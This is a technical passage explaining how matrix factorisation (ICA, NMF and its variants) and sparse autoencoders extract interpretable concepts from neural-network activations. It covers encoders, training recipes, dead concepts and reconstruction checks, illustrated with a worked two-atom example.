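ICA can provably recover the concepts if they are independent and non-Gaussian, and if there are no more of them than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, doubts that activations meet these conditions. Superposition in particular implies more concepts than dimensions. ICA's codes are also signed and measured from the mean, so an absent concept usually has a small non-zero strength.

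ICA cannot reconstruct activations better than PCA, at least with the common FastICA algorithm, which uses PCA for whitening. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that k ICA components span the same subspace as the first k principal components. ICA only chooses different axes within that subspace.

Standard ICA often fails to converge on language model activations. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, fitted it to a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, and it converged on only 2 of the 12 layers. They then rescaled every activation to length 1, which limits the influence of outliers but discards differences in length, and accepted a fit once about 95% of its components had settled. These two changes raised the number of usable layers to 10.

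### Encoding with non-negative least squares

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the codes or the atoms. Concepts can therefore only add to a reconstruction, never cancel part of another concept, and this favours atoms that represent parts. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) illustrates this with 2,429 small greyscale photographs of faces, for which the 49 atoms look like eyes, noses, moustaches and lips.

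To encode a new activation, NMF keeps the dictionary fixed and solves a small optimisation problem called non-negative least squares:

minimise ‖a − Vz‖² over all z with no negative entries.

For a = (2.2, 1.6), setting the derivatives of the error to zero corrects the dot products, 2.2 and 2.6, for the atoms' overlap of 0.6:

z1 + 0.6·z2 = 2.2 and 0.6·z1 + z2 = 2.6.

The solution is z = (1, 2), the correct code. Both strengths are positive, so the constraint makes no difference here.

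For the activation (0.3, 0.8), ordinary least squares gives the code (−0.3, 1), whose negative entry NMF forbids. The best permitted code is (0, 0.82), which reconstructs the activation as about (0.49, 0.66). There, raising z1 would increase the error and lowering it would break the constraint, so z1 stays at exactly zero. Gillis gives this as the general reason for the zeros in NMF. At a solution, for each entry of the codes and atoms, either the entry is zero or the derivative of the error with respect to it is zero.

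Replacing −0.3 with 0 in the ordinary solution would leave z2 at 1 and the error at 0.30, compared with 0.24 for the true optimum. Comparing the activation with each atom separately would also fail, because the atoms overlap. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) does use cosine similarity, but to detect its concepts in new text, where it makes scores comparable across methods.

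### Fitting the dictionary by alternation

Fitting the codes and the dictionary together is much harder than encoding, because the error is not convex in both at once. Finding the best NMF is NP-hard in general. With either factor fixed, however, finding the other is a convex problem, and most algorithms exploit this by alternating:

1. Choose the number of concepts k and a starting dictionary V.
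2. Hold V fixed and find the codes Z. This is the encoding problem above, solved separately for each of the n activations.
3. Hold Z fixed and find V. This splits into p non-negative least-squares problems, one for each coordinate of the activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error almost stops falling.

No step can increase the error, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is far from the best one.

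Solving each step exactly is slow, so many programs only improve the factors a little each time. A popular rule, the multiplicative update, multiplies each entry of Z by the matching entry of AV and divides it by the matching entry of ZVᵀV. This keeps the entries non-negative without further checks, but an entry that reaches zero stays there. In Gillis's tests on faces and documents, multiplicative updates were slow, and hierarchical alternating least squares, which updates one column at a time, gave the best results. Solving without the non-negativity constraint and then setting negative entries to zero took little computation but sometimes made the error oscillate.

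### Starting points and rival solutions

The starting dictionary can determine which concepts the algorithm finds. If the activations are mixtures of v1 and v2 in various amounts, an algorithm that starts from v1 and v2 finds codes with zero error and stops. It also reaches zero error and stops if it starts from the plain neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because any non-negative activation is a non-negative weighted sum of these. The code for a is then (2.2, 1.6) instead of (1, 2), and the objective doesn't favour either code.

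With 20 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, using single neurons as atoms would rarely fit so well, but other dictionaries can still fit equally well. Gillis gives an example with the four activations (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). One exact solution uses the first three as atoms, so that each concept is a pair of neurons that fire together, and codes the fourth as half their sum. Another uses the three individual neurons as the concepts.

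*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that NMF has a unique solution under assumptions such as each concept appearing almost alone in some data point. Gillis's example shows that this condition is not sufficient. Its first three activations are pure cases of the first solution's concepts, yet the second solution still exists. A stricter requirement is that the atoms themselves be activations from the data. In the ideal case, a simple procedure then finds them. It divides each activation by the sum of its entries, picks the longest resulting vector, removes that vector's direction from all the others, and repeats.

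Applied to v1, v2 and a, the procedure picks v1 first because it is the longest, with a length of 1 against 0.71 for v2 and 0.72 for a. Removing v1's direction leaves lengths of 0.57 for v2 and 0.42 for a, so it picks v2 next. It finds both concepts, but only because each occurred alone, which is plausible for small image crops and less so for pooled sentences.

Ordinary NMF instead relies on sensible starting points, such as random numbers, k-means centroids or the non-negative parts of an SVD. *FACE* uses the SVD-based start for speed and stability. Langville, Meyer and colleagues (2014) compare six starting procedures in *Algorithms, Initializations, and Convergence for the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* and note that alternating least squares is especially sensitive to the choice. A user can fit from several starts and keep the result with the lowest error, but different solutions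 may have the same error, as the two-atom example shows. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs of CRAFT but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a unique solution.

### How many concepts?

Increasing the number of concepts, k, never raises the lowest achievable error, so choosing k by error alone would always lead to more concepts. Gillis lists three common ways to choose k: trying several values on the task at hand, looking for the point where the singular values of A become small, and asking an expert. The singular values show how many dimensions the data occupy, which may differ from the number of concepts when concepts overlap.

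Changing k can also change every atom in NMF, whereas the first ten principal components in PCA are the same whether a user asks for ten or twenty. Shafran and colleagues fitted between 100 and 400 concepts to language models. When they factorised the resulting atoms again into fewer concepts, related concepts merged. For example, JavaScript and Python merged into programming. This suggests that k partly sets the level of detail, and that several values may be reasonable for the same activations.

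### Activations with negative numbers

The simplest way to apply NMF to activations with negative values is to set those values to zero, which the NMF class in Interpreto's *Optimization-based Dictionary Learning* offers as an option. This discards any information they carried. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* instead subtracts each coordinate's minimum, which keeps the information but moves the origin. If a coordinate ranges from −3 to 3, an atom with a zero there now stands for −3, when it should mean that the concept has no effect on that coordinate.

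Semi-NMF avoids both problems by keeping the codes non-negative and letting the atoms have any sign. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, derive it by relaxing k-means. A k-means code is a single 1, and semi-NMF replaces it with any non-negative strengths, so several concepts can be active at once. Given the codes, the best dictionary has a direct formula,

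V = AᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹,

and only the codes need a multiplicative update. Ding and colleagues start from a k-means clustering, with 0.2 added to every code so that no entry is stuck at zero.

When atoms can have both positive and negative entries, they can cancel each other, so the codes tend to be less sparse. Users often add sparsity by other means. *DUNE* (2026) penalises the sum of the codes, while Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest entries of each atom, so that each concept combines only a few neurons.

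Convex NMF instead restricts the atoms further, to weighted averages of the recorded activations. Each atom then resembles a cluster centre, and its weights show which inputs it came from. In a tiny example of seven data points with both positive and negative values, Ding and colleagues found errors of 0.2794 for both SVD and semi-NMF and 0.3088, about 10% higher, for convex NMF. Convex NMF's codes were sparser, with four of 14 entries equal to zero, compared with none of semi-NMF's.

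Memory is a larger problem. Ding and colleagues' update for convex NMF uses a table of dot products between every pair of activations. For the 187,890 words of film reviews in the previous section, that table would have about 35 billion entries and take up 141 GB, about 245 times as much as the activations.

### When factorisation is still the better choice

These methods remain in use in 2025 and 2026, mostly where the data or the number of concepts is small. The classic case is explaining one class of an image classifier. The activations often come from a ReLU, so they are non-negative and NMF applies directly, and a person can look through all the concepts. Each class has its own small dictionary, although the dictionaries of all classes together may contain more atoms than the layer has dimensions. The class still needs enough examples, and Fel and colleagues warn that CRAFT's concepts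 may be worse when data are very scarce.

Small datasets also arise when each data point is expensive. In *Emergent Symbolic Structure in Health Foundation Models*, Katuwal, Koparkar and colleagues (2026) analysed networks trained on wearable-sensor data. They averaged each person's activations, which left 30,000 vectors of 256 numbers, one per person. They fitted PCA, ICA and NMF, and focused on ICA when interpreting the components because its components had the most selective associations with health conditions and traits such as age.

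Factorisation suits a quick first look at a language model or a focused study of one layer. Liu and Han's ICA used a million activations per layer, whereas each autoencoder in Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. They suggest using ICA to decide where a larger dictionary is worth training. Shafran and colleagues chose semi-NMF partly because its table of codes records which tokens contributed to each concept, and they report that it steered the model's text better than public sparse autoencoders did. Trying several methods takes little extra work, since Interpreto provides all those in the table above, largely through Overcomplete, a library from the Kempner Institute at Harvard.

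The main obstacle is scale, because a factorisation that fits the whole table at once must hold a code for every activation. *DUNE* limited semi-NMF to 400,000 tokens so that the codes would fit in a graphics card's memory. With 8 billion activations and only 1,000 concepts, Z would take 32 terabytes at four bytes per entry. NMF and its variants are also slow at encoding after the fit, because they need a separate optimisation for every new activation, whereas PCA and ICA need only a single matrix multiplication.

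## Fitting a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder avoids the separate optimisation that NMF needs for every new activation. It learns an encoder along with the dictionary, so that encoding usually takes one matrix multiplication and one simple non-linear step. For an activation a, the standard form is

u = W(a − b) + c,
z = σ(u),
â = Vz + b.

W has one row of weights wi for each concept, and the columns of V are the atoms. The encoder subtracts the vector b from the activation and the decoder adds it back, while c gives each concept its own offset. The entries of u are the pre-activations, and the function σ turns most of them into zeros. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise the average of

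‖a − â‖² + λ·S(z) + α·L_aux.

S penalizes codes that are not sparse, and L_aux is an auxiliary loss that keeps concepts from falling out of use. Several variants drop one or both terms.

### Why overlapping atoms inflate the code

Suppose that W simply contains the atoms, that b and c are zero and that σ is a ReLU. For a = (2.2, 1.6) in the two-atom example, the ReLU leaves both dot products unchanged, so the code is (2.2, 2.6) instead of (1, 2). The excess comes from the atoms' overlap of 0.6:

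v1·a = 1 + 0.6·2 = 2.2, and v2·a = 2 + 0.6·1 = 2.6.

The decoder then adds both inflated strengths, so the reconstruction is (3.76, 2.08) and the linear network's output rises from 3 to 4.8.

Offsets can't fix this in general. Setting c to (−1.2, −0.6) gives the right code for this activation, but it also turns the code for v1 alone into (0, 0), so the encoder misses that concept. Changing the rows of W to (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) gives the correct code, (1, 2), because W is then the exact inverse of the dictionary. No such inverse exists when there are more atoms than dimensions, so the encoder has to rely on few concepts being active at once and on their atoms being nearly perpendicular.

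Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, make the same point using the mutual coherence of a dictionary, which is the largest absolute dot product between any two of its unit-length atoms. The theoretical guarantee that an encoder can find the right code in a single pass holds only if the coherence is small, and in the example it is 0.6.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

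The first sparse autoencoders for language models, such as those of Bricken and colleagues, used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, S(z) = z1 + … + zk. Ideally, we would penalise the number of active concepts, known as L0, but this number changes in jumps and has no useful derivative. The L1 penalty has a useful derivative and pushes each positive strength down at the same rate until it reaches zero.

The penalty also weakens concepts that should be active, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the two-atom example with λ = 0.32, the code that minimises the squared error plus the penalty is (0.9, 1.9). Both concepts are correctly active, but each is 0.1 too weak. The loss causes this shrinkage, so even a perfect encoder would produce it, whereas the inflated code above came from the encoder.

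*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by freezing the decoder and the set of active concepts, then searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU autoencoders, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's own. For autoencoders without an L1 penalty, they were not consistently higher or lower. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two kinds, so the ReLU autoencoders must also have chosen worse concepts or learned worse atoms.

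Rescaling alone can also lower an L1 penalty. Halving all the strengths and doubling the length of all the atoms halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every atom at 1. The alternative is to multiply each strength by the length of its atom in the penalty.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. The user sets the number of active concepts directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. With K = 1, the example's code is (0, 2.6).

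The fixed number is also its weakness, because every activation gets K concepts however much information it holds. An autoencoder can also become too specialised for its K. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction became much worse when they allowed considerably more concepts after training than during it. Adding a second loss, computed with 4K concepts and given an eighth of the weight, solved this but made performance at K slightly worse.

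*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch. For n activations, BatchTopK keeps the n × K largest pre-activations in the batch, regardless of which activations they come from. Suppose K = 1 and a batch contains a = (2.2, 1.6), whose largest pre-activations are 2.6 and 2.2, and the weak activation (0.5, 0), whose pre-activations are 0.5 and 0.3. TopK keeps 2.6 from the first and 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 2.6 and 2.2, both from the first, and leaves the second with no active concepts. On GPT-2, the number of active concepts ranged from one to more than 80 and was smallest at the token that marks the beginning of a text.

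This makes an activation's code depend on what else is in the batch, which would be unacceptable in an explanation. After training, BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold,

θ = the average, over many batches, of the smallest strength that survived,

and keeps every pre-activation above it. A user who forgets to make the switch will get different codes for the same text in different batches. Interpreto makes it automatically at the end of fitting. A comment in its code explains that the underlying library doesn't do so, and that the setting changes the encoding drastically.

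### JumpReLU and its missing gradient

JumpReLU gives each concept its own threshold θi, learned during training. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. With both thresholds at 2.4, the example's code is again (0, 2.6).

With a plain ReLU, the offset c that removes false positives also changes the strengths of concepts that are present. For example, the activation v1 contains none of concept 2, but its pre-activation for concept 2 is 0.6. An offset of −0.6 removes this false positive, but it also lowers a true strength of 2 to 1.4. A threshold of 0.7 removes the false positive without changing the true strength.

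*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains JumpReLU autoencoders with a penalty on L0 itself. Gradient descent cannot use either term of the loss to adjust a threshold, because both terms are flat as the threshold changes, except where they jump. In the example, raising θ2 from 2.4 to 2.41 leaves it below 2.6, so the code, the reconstruction and the number of active concepts all stay the same. The derivative is therefore zero. Raising θ2 past 2.6 switches the concept off and makes the loss jump.

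The average loss over many activations is not flat, however. Some pre-activations always lie just above the threshold, and a small rise switches those off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope of the average loss as

(R − λ)·p(θi),

where p(θi) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. R is the average of 2θi·vi·(a − â) over the activations that lie there, and it measures how much reconstruction suffers when they lose the concept. If R is less than λ, the concept is not worth its penalty at that strength, and gradient descent raises the threshold. If R is greater than λ, the threshold falls.

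The software estimates this slope from a batch using a substitute derivative, known as a straight-through estimator. It treats the vertical jump as a steep ramp of width ε centred on the threshold, so only activations whose pre-activations fall on the ramp contribute a gradient. The forward computation keeps the real jump. The estimate is noisy if ε is so small that few activations fall on the ramp, and a large ε includes activations that a small change in the threshold would not affect. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 works well across models and layers once the activations have been scaled to a mean squared length of 1. Only the thresholds need the substitute, because an active concept's strength has an ordinary derivative with respect to the activation.

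The weight λ on the L0 penalty, like the weight on L1, does not directly set the number of active concepts, so reaching a chosen sparsity can take several runs. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues instead penalised the squared difference between L0 and a target. They also penalised concepts that were active too often, and in the strictest version no concept was active on more than 10% of tokens.

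The three newer encoders reconstruct activations about equally well. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall among the methods they compared. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK, and often slightly better, on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, although JumpReLU degraded Gemma's predictions less at two of three sparsity levels. Since each team found its own method slightly better, these results are a weak basis for choosing among them, and all three remained in use in 2026.

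### Matching pursuit

The encoders so far compute all pre-activations at once. Matching pursuit, a classical algorithm that Costa and colleagues turned into an autoencoder, chooses one concept at a time:

1. Start with the residual r equal to the activation.
2. Find the atom with the largest dot product with r, and add that dot product to the concept's strength.
3. Subtract the atom's contribution from r.
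4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In the example, the first step picks v2 with strength 2.6 and leaves the residual (0.64, −0.48). The dot product of v1 with this residual is 0.64, down from 2.2, because the subtraction removed everything that v2 could account for. The code after two steps is (0.64, 2.6). A third step changes nothing, since neither atom now has a positive dot product with the residual. The strength of v2 was too high when the algorithm chose it, and the algorithm never reduces it.

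According to the documentation for the Kempner Institute's *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit SAE (OMPSAE)*, orthogonal matching pursuit refits all the chosen strengths after each step, including those from earlier steps. It uses non-negative least squares, the method that NMF uses for encoding. After two steps, the strengths are (1, 2).

| Encoder, with W equal to the atoms | Code | Squared error | Output (true value 3) |
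|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.2, 2.6) | 2.66 | 4.8 |
| Top-1 | (0, 2.6) | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 2.4 | (0, 2.6) | 0.64 | 2.6 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | (0.64, 2.6) | 0.23 | 3.24 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | (1, 2) | 0 | 3 |

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with four one-pass encoders on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With 10 active concepts, matching pursuit's reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the other encoders levelled off. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but the ones it chose for any single image overlapped less. It tended to pick atoms that looked like whole digits first and then refine the picture with pen strokes, and nested concepts like these overlap. Matching pursuit is slower because each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so 50 active concepts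 take 50 rounds where TopK needs one.

### The geometry that each encoder assumes

Two encoders with similar reconstruction errors can find different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every encoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space and will miss concepts arranged differently.

The argument starts from a concept's receptive field, the set of activations on which the concept is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU, a concept is active when a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. These encoders can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from all the others. TopK makes concepts compete, so its receptive fields are narrower and depend mainly on direction. But it gives every activation the same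 number of concepts, and so assumes that all concepts need equally many dimensions.

Real networks seem to break both assumptions. Earlier work found that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, and that in others a vector's length matters as well as its direction. A flat boundary cannot pick out short vectors if longer ones point the same way.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on artificial clusters of points, each standing for one concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well a single dimension of the code picked out a cluster. F1 is 1 when there are no false positives and no misses. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space filled between 6 and 126 dimensions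 each. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more concepts for clusters with more dimensions.

SpaDE, an encoder from the same paper, measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points and gives non-zero strengths to only some of them, often the nearest. It separated the artificial clusters almost perfectly and scored highest on activations from DINOv2, an image model, for ten classes of pictures.

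The experiments support the claim that encoders differ, but they favour SpaDE. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts were mutually exclusive, whereas sparse autoencoders are usually used because several concepts add up in one activation. SpaDE's strengths always sum to 1, so it could not return the code (1, 2). It has also done less well on a language model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, while the autoencoders in the main experiments all explained more than 85%.

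Encoders can also make assumptions about the data's order. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK implicitly treats the codes of different tokens as independent, an odd assumption for neighbouring words in a sentence. If a concept seems to be missing, it is therefore worth fitting a second kind of encoder before concluding that the network does not represent it.

### The training loop

Most recipes start with atoms in random directions, scaled to length 1, and copy them into W. Before its first update, an autoencoder therefore produces roughly the inflated ReLU code described above. Training then changes the atoms and W independently. The offsets c start at zero. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) sets b to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them, which deals with the large means that Simon and colleagues found so harmful.

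Each training step draws a batch of shuffled activations, encodes and decodes them, and computes the loss. The Adam optimiser then adjusts the weights, and the software rescales every atom to length 1. McDougall and colleagues also remove the part of each atom's gradient that points along the atom, since the rescaling would cancel it. Unit length matters even without an L1 penalty, because TopK compares strengths across concepts, and this comparison is only meaningful if equal strengths contribute vectors of equal length.

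The table compares Interpreto's documented defaults with the settings of two large runs, Gemma Scope 2 and the one in *Size Doesn't Matter* on a middle layer of Qwen3-8B.

| | Interpreto | *Size Doesn't Matter* | McDougall and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | User's choice | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
| Concepts | User's choice (100 in the example) | 65,536 | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Active concepts | Depends on the encoder | 80 | Targets from 10 to 150 |
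| Optimiser | Adam | Adam | Adam |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, constant | 0.00005, falling over the last fifth | 0.00007 |
| Warm-up of the learning rate | None | 1,000 steps | 1,000 steps |

Interpreto makes 20 passes, or epochs, over the stored activations. For the 187,890 words of film reviews, that is 184 batches per pass and 3,680 steps in total. *Size Doesn't Matter* uses 500 million activations, each once, over 244,140 steps. Its encoder and decoder together contain 537 million weights. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that a medium-sized run of 30,000 steps on about 123 million tokens took three hours on one H100 graphics card.

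Interpreto's default loss is the mean squared error alone. That is enough for TopK, but a plain ReLU autoencoder needs a different loss, because this one has no penalty to encourage sparse codes. Large runs that use a sparsity penalty often introduce it gradually. McDougall and colleagues raise its weight from zero over the first 50,000 steps, presumably so that concepts can become useful before the penalty discourages them from being active.

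The learning rate should fall as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training still converged was proportional to 1/√k, where k is the number of concepts. By this rule, going from Interpreto's 100 concepts to 65,536 would lower the rate by a factor of about 26. The rates in the table differ by a factor of 20, though the agreement may be partly luck, since the networks and encoders differ.

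### How many concepts, and how many active?

The number of concepts, k, is often a fixed multiple of the activation's length. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of autoencoders from the developers of the Qwen models, mostly uses 16 concepts per dimension and goes up to 64. Having more concepts requires more data, but the amount grows more slowly than k. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as k to the power of 0.6 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for GPT-4, so ten times as many concepts needed four to four and a half times as many tokens. Their largest autoencoder, for GPT-4, had 16 million concepts and used 40 billion tokens.

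As with factorisation, reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to the number of concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an atom for every possible activation, and so reconstruct everything perfectly with one active concept at a time. We would learn nothing about the structure of the data from such a dictionary.

Matryoshka training avoids committing to one dictionary size by dividing the dictionary into groups. It requires the first group to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first two together, and so on. The early concepts therefore have to be general, and later ones can add detail. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses groups that contain an eighth, an eighth, a quarter and half of the concepts. Google DeepMind (2025) says the technique helped the autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2 detect more useful concepts.

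The target sparsity can change what the concepts mean. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder with the wrong number of active concepts learns incorrect ones. When too few are active, a single atom represents several concepts that often occur together. BatchTopK uses one threshold for the whole dictionary, so it can have too many active concepts for some purposes and too few for others at the same time. JumpReLU seems to work better when many concepts are active, and the suggested reason is that it can learn a separate threshold for each concept.

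A poor target for the number of active concepts may not show up in the reconstruction error. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted JumpReLU autoencoders to Qwen3-1.7B with targets of 80 and 160. The higher target hardly changed the share of variance explained, but it generally preserved the model's predictions better. Recent releases mostly aim for between 50 and 160 active concepts, and it makes sense to fit autoencoders with at least two different targets.

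### Dead concepts

A concept dies when it is no longer active on any input. TopK selects only the largest pre-activations, and a concept that it never selects has no effect on the reconstruction. The concept's weights then receive no gradient, so training does not reactivate it. The same happens with a ReLU when a concept's pre-activation is always negative.

Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million concepts were alive, and up to 90% of the concepts in their own autoencoders died when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by starting W as a copy of the atoms and adding an auxiliary loss.

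The auxiliary loss gives dead concepts the work that the live ones have left undone. It takes the reconstruction error e = a − â, selects the dead concepts with the largest pre-activations (usually 512 of them), and uses them to build an approximation ê. The extra term is

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²,

usually with a weight α of 1/32. In the two-atom example, Top-1 leaves the error (0.64, −0.48), and this term trains the unused concept 1 to reconstruct it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) specifies that e is a frozen target. Without that, the live concepts could lower the auxiliary loss by making errors that the dead ones find easy to match. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also shrinks the term when few concepts are dead, so that it doesn't disturb an autoencoder that is working well.

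An older remedy, resampling, replaces dead concepts outright. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that finds the activation with the largest error in the current batch and resets the dead concept to point towards that error.

*Qwen-Scope* used the auxiliary loss with the usual weight, and almost all its autoencoders ended with a negligible number of dead concepts. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that autoencoders with a smaller K, and therefore sparser codes, took much longer to revive their dead concepts, especially if the dictionary was large, and some never revived them all. Reported death rates depend on how a dead concept is defined. Gao and colleagues count a concept as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, whereas *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* uses a threshold of only 100 training steps for GPT-2.

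### Tying the atoms to the data

Paulo and Belrose showed that even an autoencoder with no dead concepts may find a different dictionary when it starts from different random weights. One suspected cause is that an atom can point in a direction that no activation resembles, as long as weighted sums of atoms closely match the activations. Hindupur and colleagues describe this only as a possible contributing cause.

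Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders as a remedy in a 2025 paper based on the Kempner Institute's Overcomplete library. Each atom must be a weighted average of real activations, or stay close to such an average. Convex NMF uses the same constraint, but gradient descent can fit an archetypal autoencoder's dictionary in batches.

The two-atom example shows why this could help. As with NMF, reconstruction alone cannot rule out the plain neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), as atoms. But if all activations are mixtures of v1 and v2, they point between those two directions, and so does any average of them. The atom (0, 1) lies outside that range, so the constraint excludes it. If each concept sometimes occurs alone, v1 and v2 are the only remaining pair that can reconstruct every activation. If concept 1 never occurs without concept 2, however, no average of activations points along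 v1, and a strict archetypal autoencoder cannot find it.

### Training on the network's output

As with factorisation, the squared error doesn't measure how much an error changes the network's output. End-to-end training instead runs the reconstruction through g and compares the outputs. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes this method as using the KL divergence instead of the reconstruction loss. The KL divergence measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

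If the output is the only target, the autoencoder can learn a code that gives the correct output but misrepresents the activation. The example's network computes y = a1 + 0.5·a2, and the correct output is 3. The code (3, 0) also gives exactly 3, and it uses one concept instead of the two in the true code (1, 2). An end-to-end loss with a sparsity penalty would therefore be lower for (3, 0), even though this code leaves out concept 2 and reconstructs the activation as (3, 0).

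McDougall and colleagues keep both targets. They first train on reconstruction and then fine-tune a few of their autoencoders for a short time with

(MSE + α·β·KL) / (1 + β), where α = MSE/KL.

MSE is the reconstruction error, and β sets how much the output counts relative to reconstruction. The factor α, unrelated to the auxiliary weight above, rescales the KL term to the size of the reconstruction error, so that the same β works for different layers and dictionary sizes. The software treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. Because of this rescaling, the value of the whole expression always equals the MSE, so anyone monitoring a run has to plot the KL divergence separately.

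Keeping the fine-tuning phase short also saves computation. Ordinary training needs only stored activations, but every end-to-end step has to run the network's later layers forwards and backpropagate through them.

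## Checking a fitted encoder before using it

An encoder returns concept strengths for any activation, even if it was fitted badly. A low training loss rules out only some failures, because it mainly measures reconstruction and sparsity on the data used for fitting. Researchers therefore run further checks, preferably on held-out activations. The concepts need separate tests, because good reconstruction does not guarantee good concepts.

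### Reconstruction error and sparsity

The relative reconstruction error compares the size of the errors with the size of the activations:

relative error = ‖A − Â‖ / ‖A‖,

where the rows of Â are the reconstructions. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that consists entirely of zeros. In the two-atom example, the Top-1 encoder reconstructs (2.2, 1.6) as (1.56, 2.08). The error has a length of 0.8 and the activation a length of 2.72, so the relative error is 0.29. Many papers report the share of squared length or variance instead. Squaring turns 0.29 into 0.086, so one author could call this reconstruction 29% wrong and another could call it 91% explained.

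A concept model can also get a low relative error by reproducing only the mean. In ESM3's middle layer, the mean is about eight times as long as the typical deviation from it, so reconstructing every activation as the mean would give a relative error of 1/√65, or about 0.12, while explaining none of the variance. Subtracting the mean before computing the error reveals this failure.

L0 is the average number of concepts with non-zero strength per input. It is only meaningful alongside the error, since an encoder can reach any L0 by discarding information. It is not useful for PCA and ICA, whose strengths are rarely exactly zero even when tiny. L0 also doesn't measure how activity is spread across concepts. If L0 is 50, the same 50 concepts may be active on every input, in which case we can't distinguish inputs by which concepts are active.

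### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

The next check replaces a with â, runs the rest of the network and measures how much worse its predictions become. For language models, Ghosh and colleagues place the result between two reference points, the original model's loss and the loss when zeros replace the activation. With L for the loss, this gives

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_â) / (L_zero − L_original).

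Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with zeros is 10 and the loss with reconstructions is 2.4. The concept model then recovers 95% of the loss, even though the increase of 0.4 multiplies the network's perplexity, a standard measure of its uncertainty about the next token, by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Zeros damage the network so badly that almost any sensible reconstruction looks good by comparison, so the increase in loss is worth reporting too.

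Ghosh and colleagues fitted a ReLU autoencoder to Gemma 2 2B on 5 million activations. It recovered 99.3% of the loss, against 99.5% for the version fitted on 500 million, but it had about 1,400 active concepts per token. The activation has only 2,304 numbers, so a person reading this code would have to understand more than half as many numbers as the network uses.

This check can also miss a wrong code that happens to give the right output, like the code (3, 0) in the two-atom example. Because the score is an average, it might barely change even if the concept model lost everything about a rare behaviour, such as refusing a request. Running the check separately on inputs that show that behaviour would reveal the loss.

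### Whether reconstructions resemble real activations

The second part of the network learned from real activations, so its response to an unnatural activation may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Fel and colleagues measure how natural the reconstructions are in two ways.

The 1-Wasserstein distance compares the reconstructions with the real activations as two clouds of points. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other. Fel and colleagues label it FID, which usually stands for a different measure, the Fréchet inception distance. A second measure, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, measures how far each reconstruction lies from the nearest real activations.

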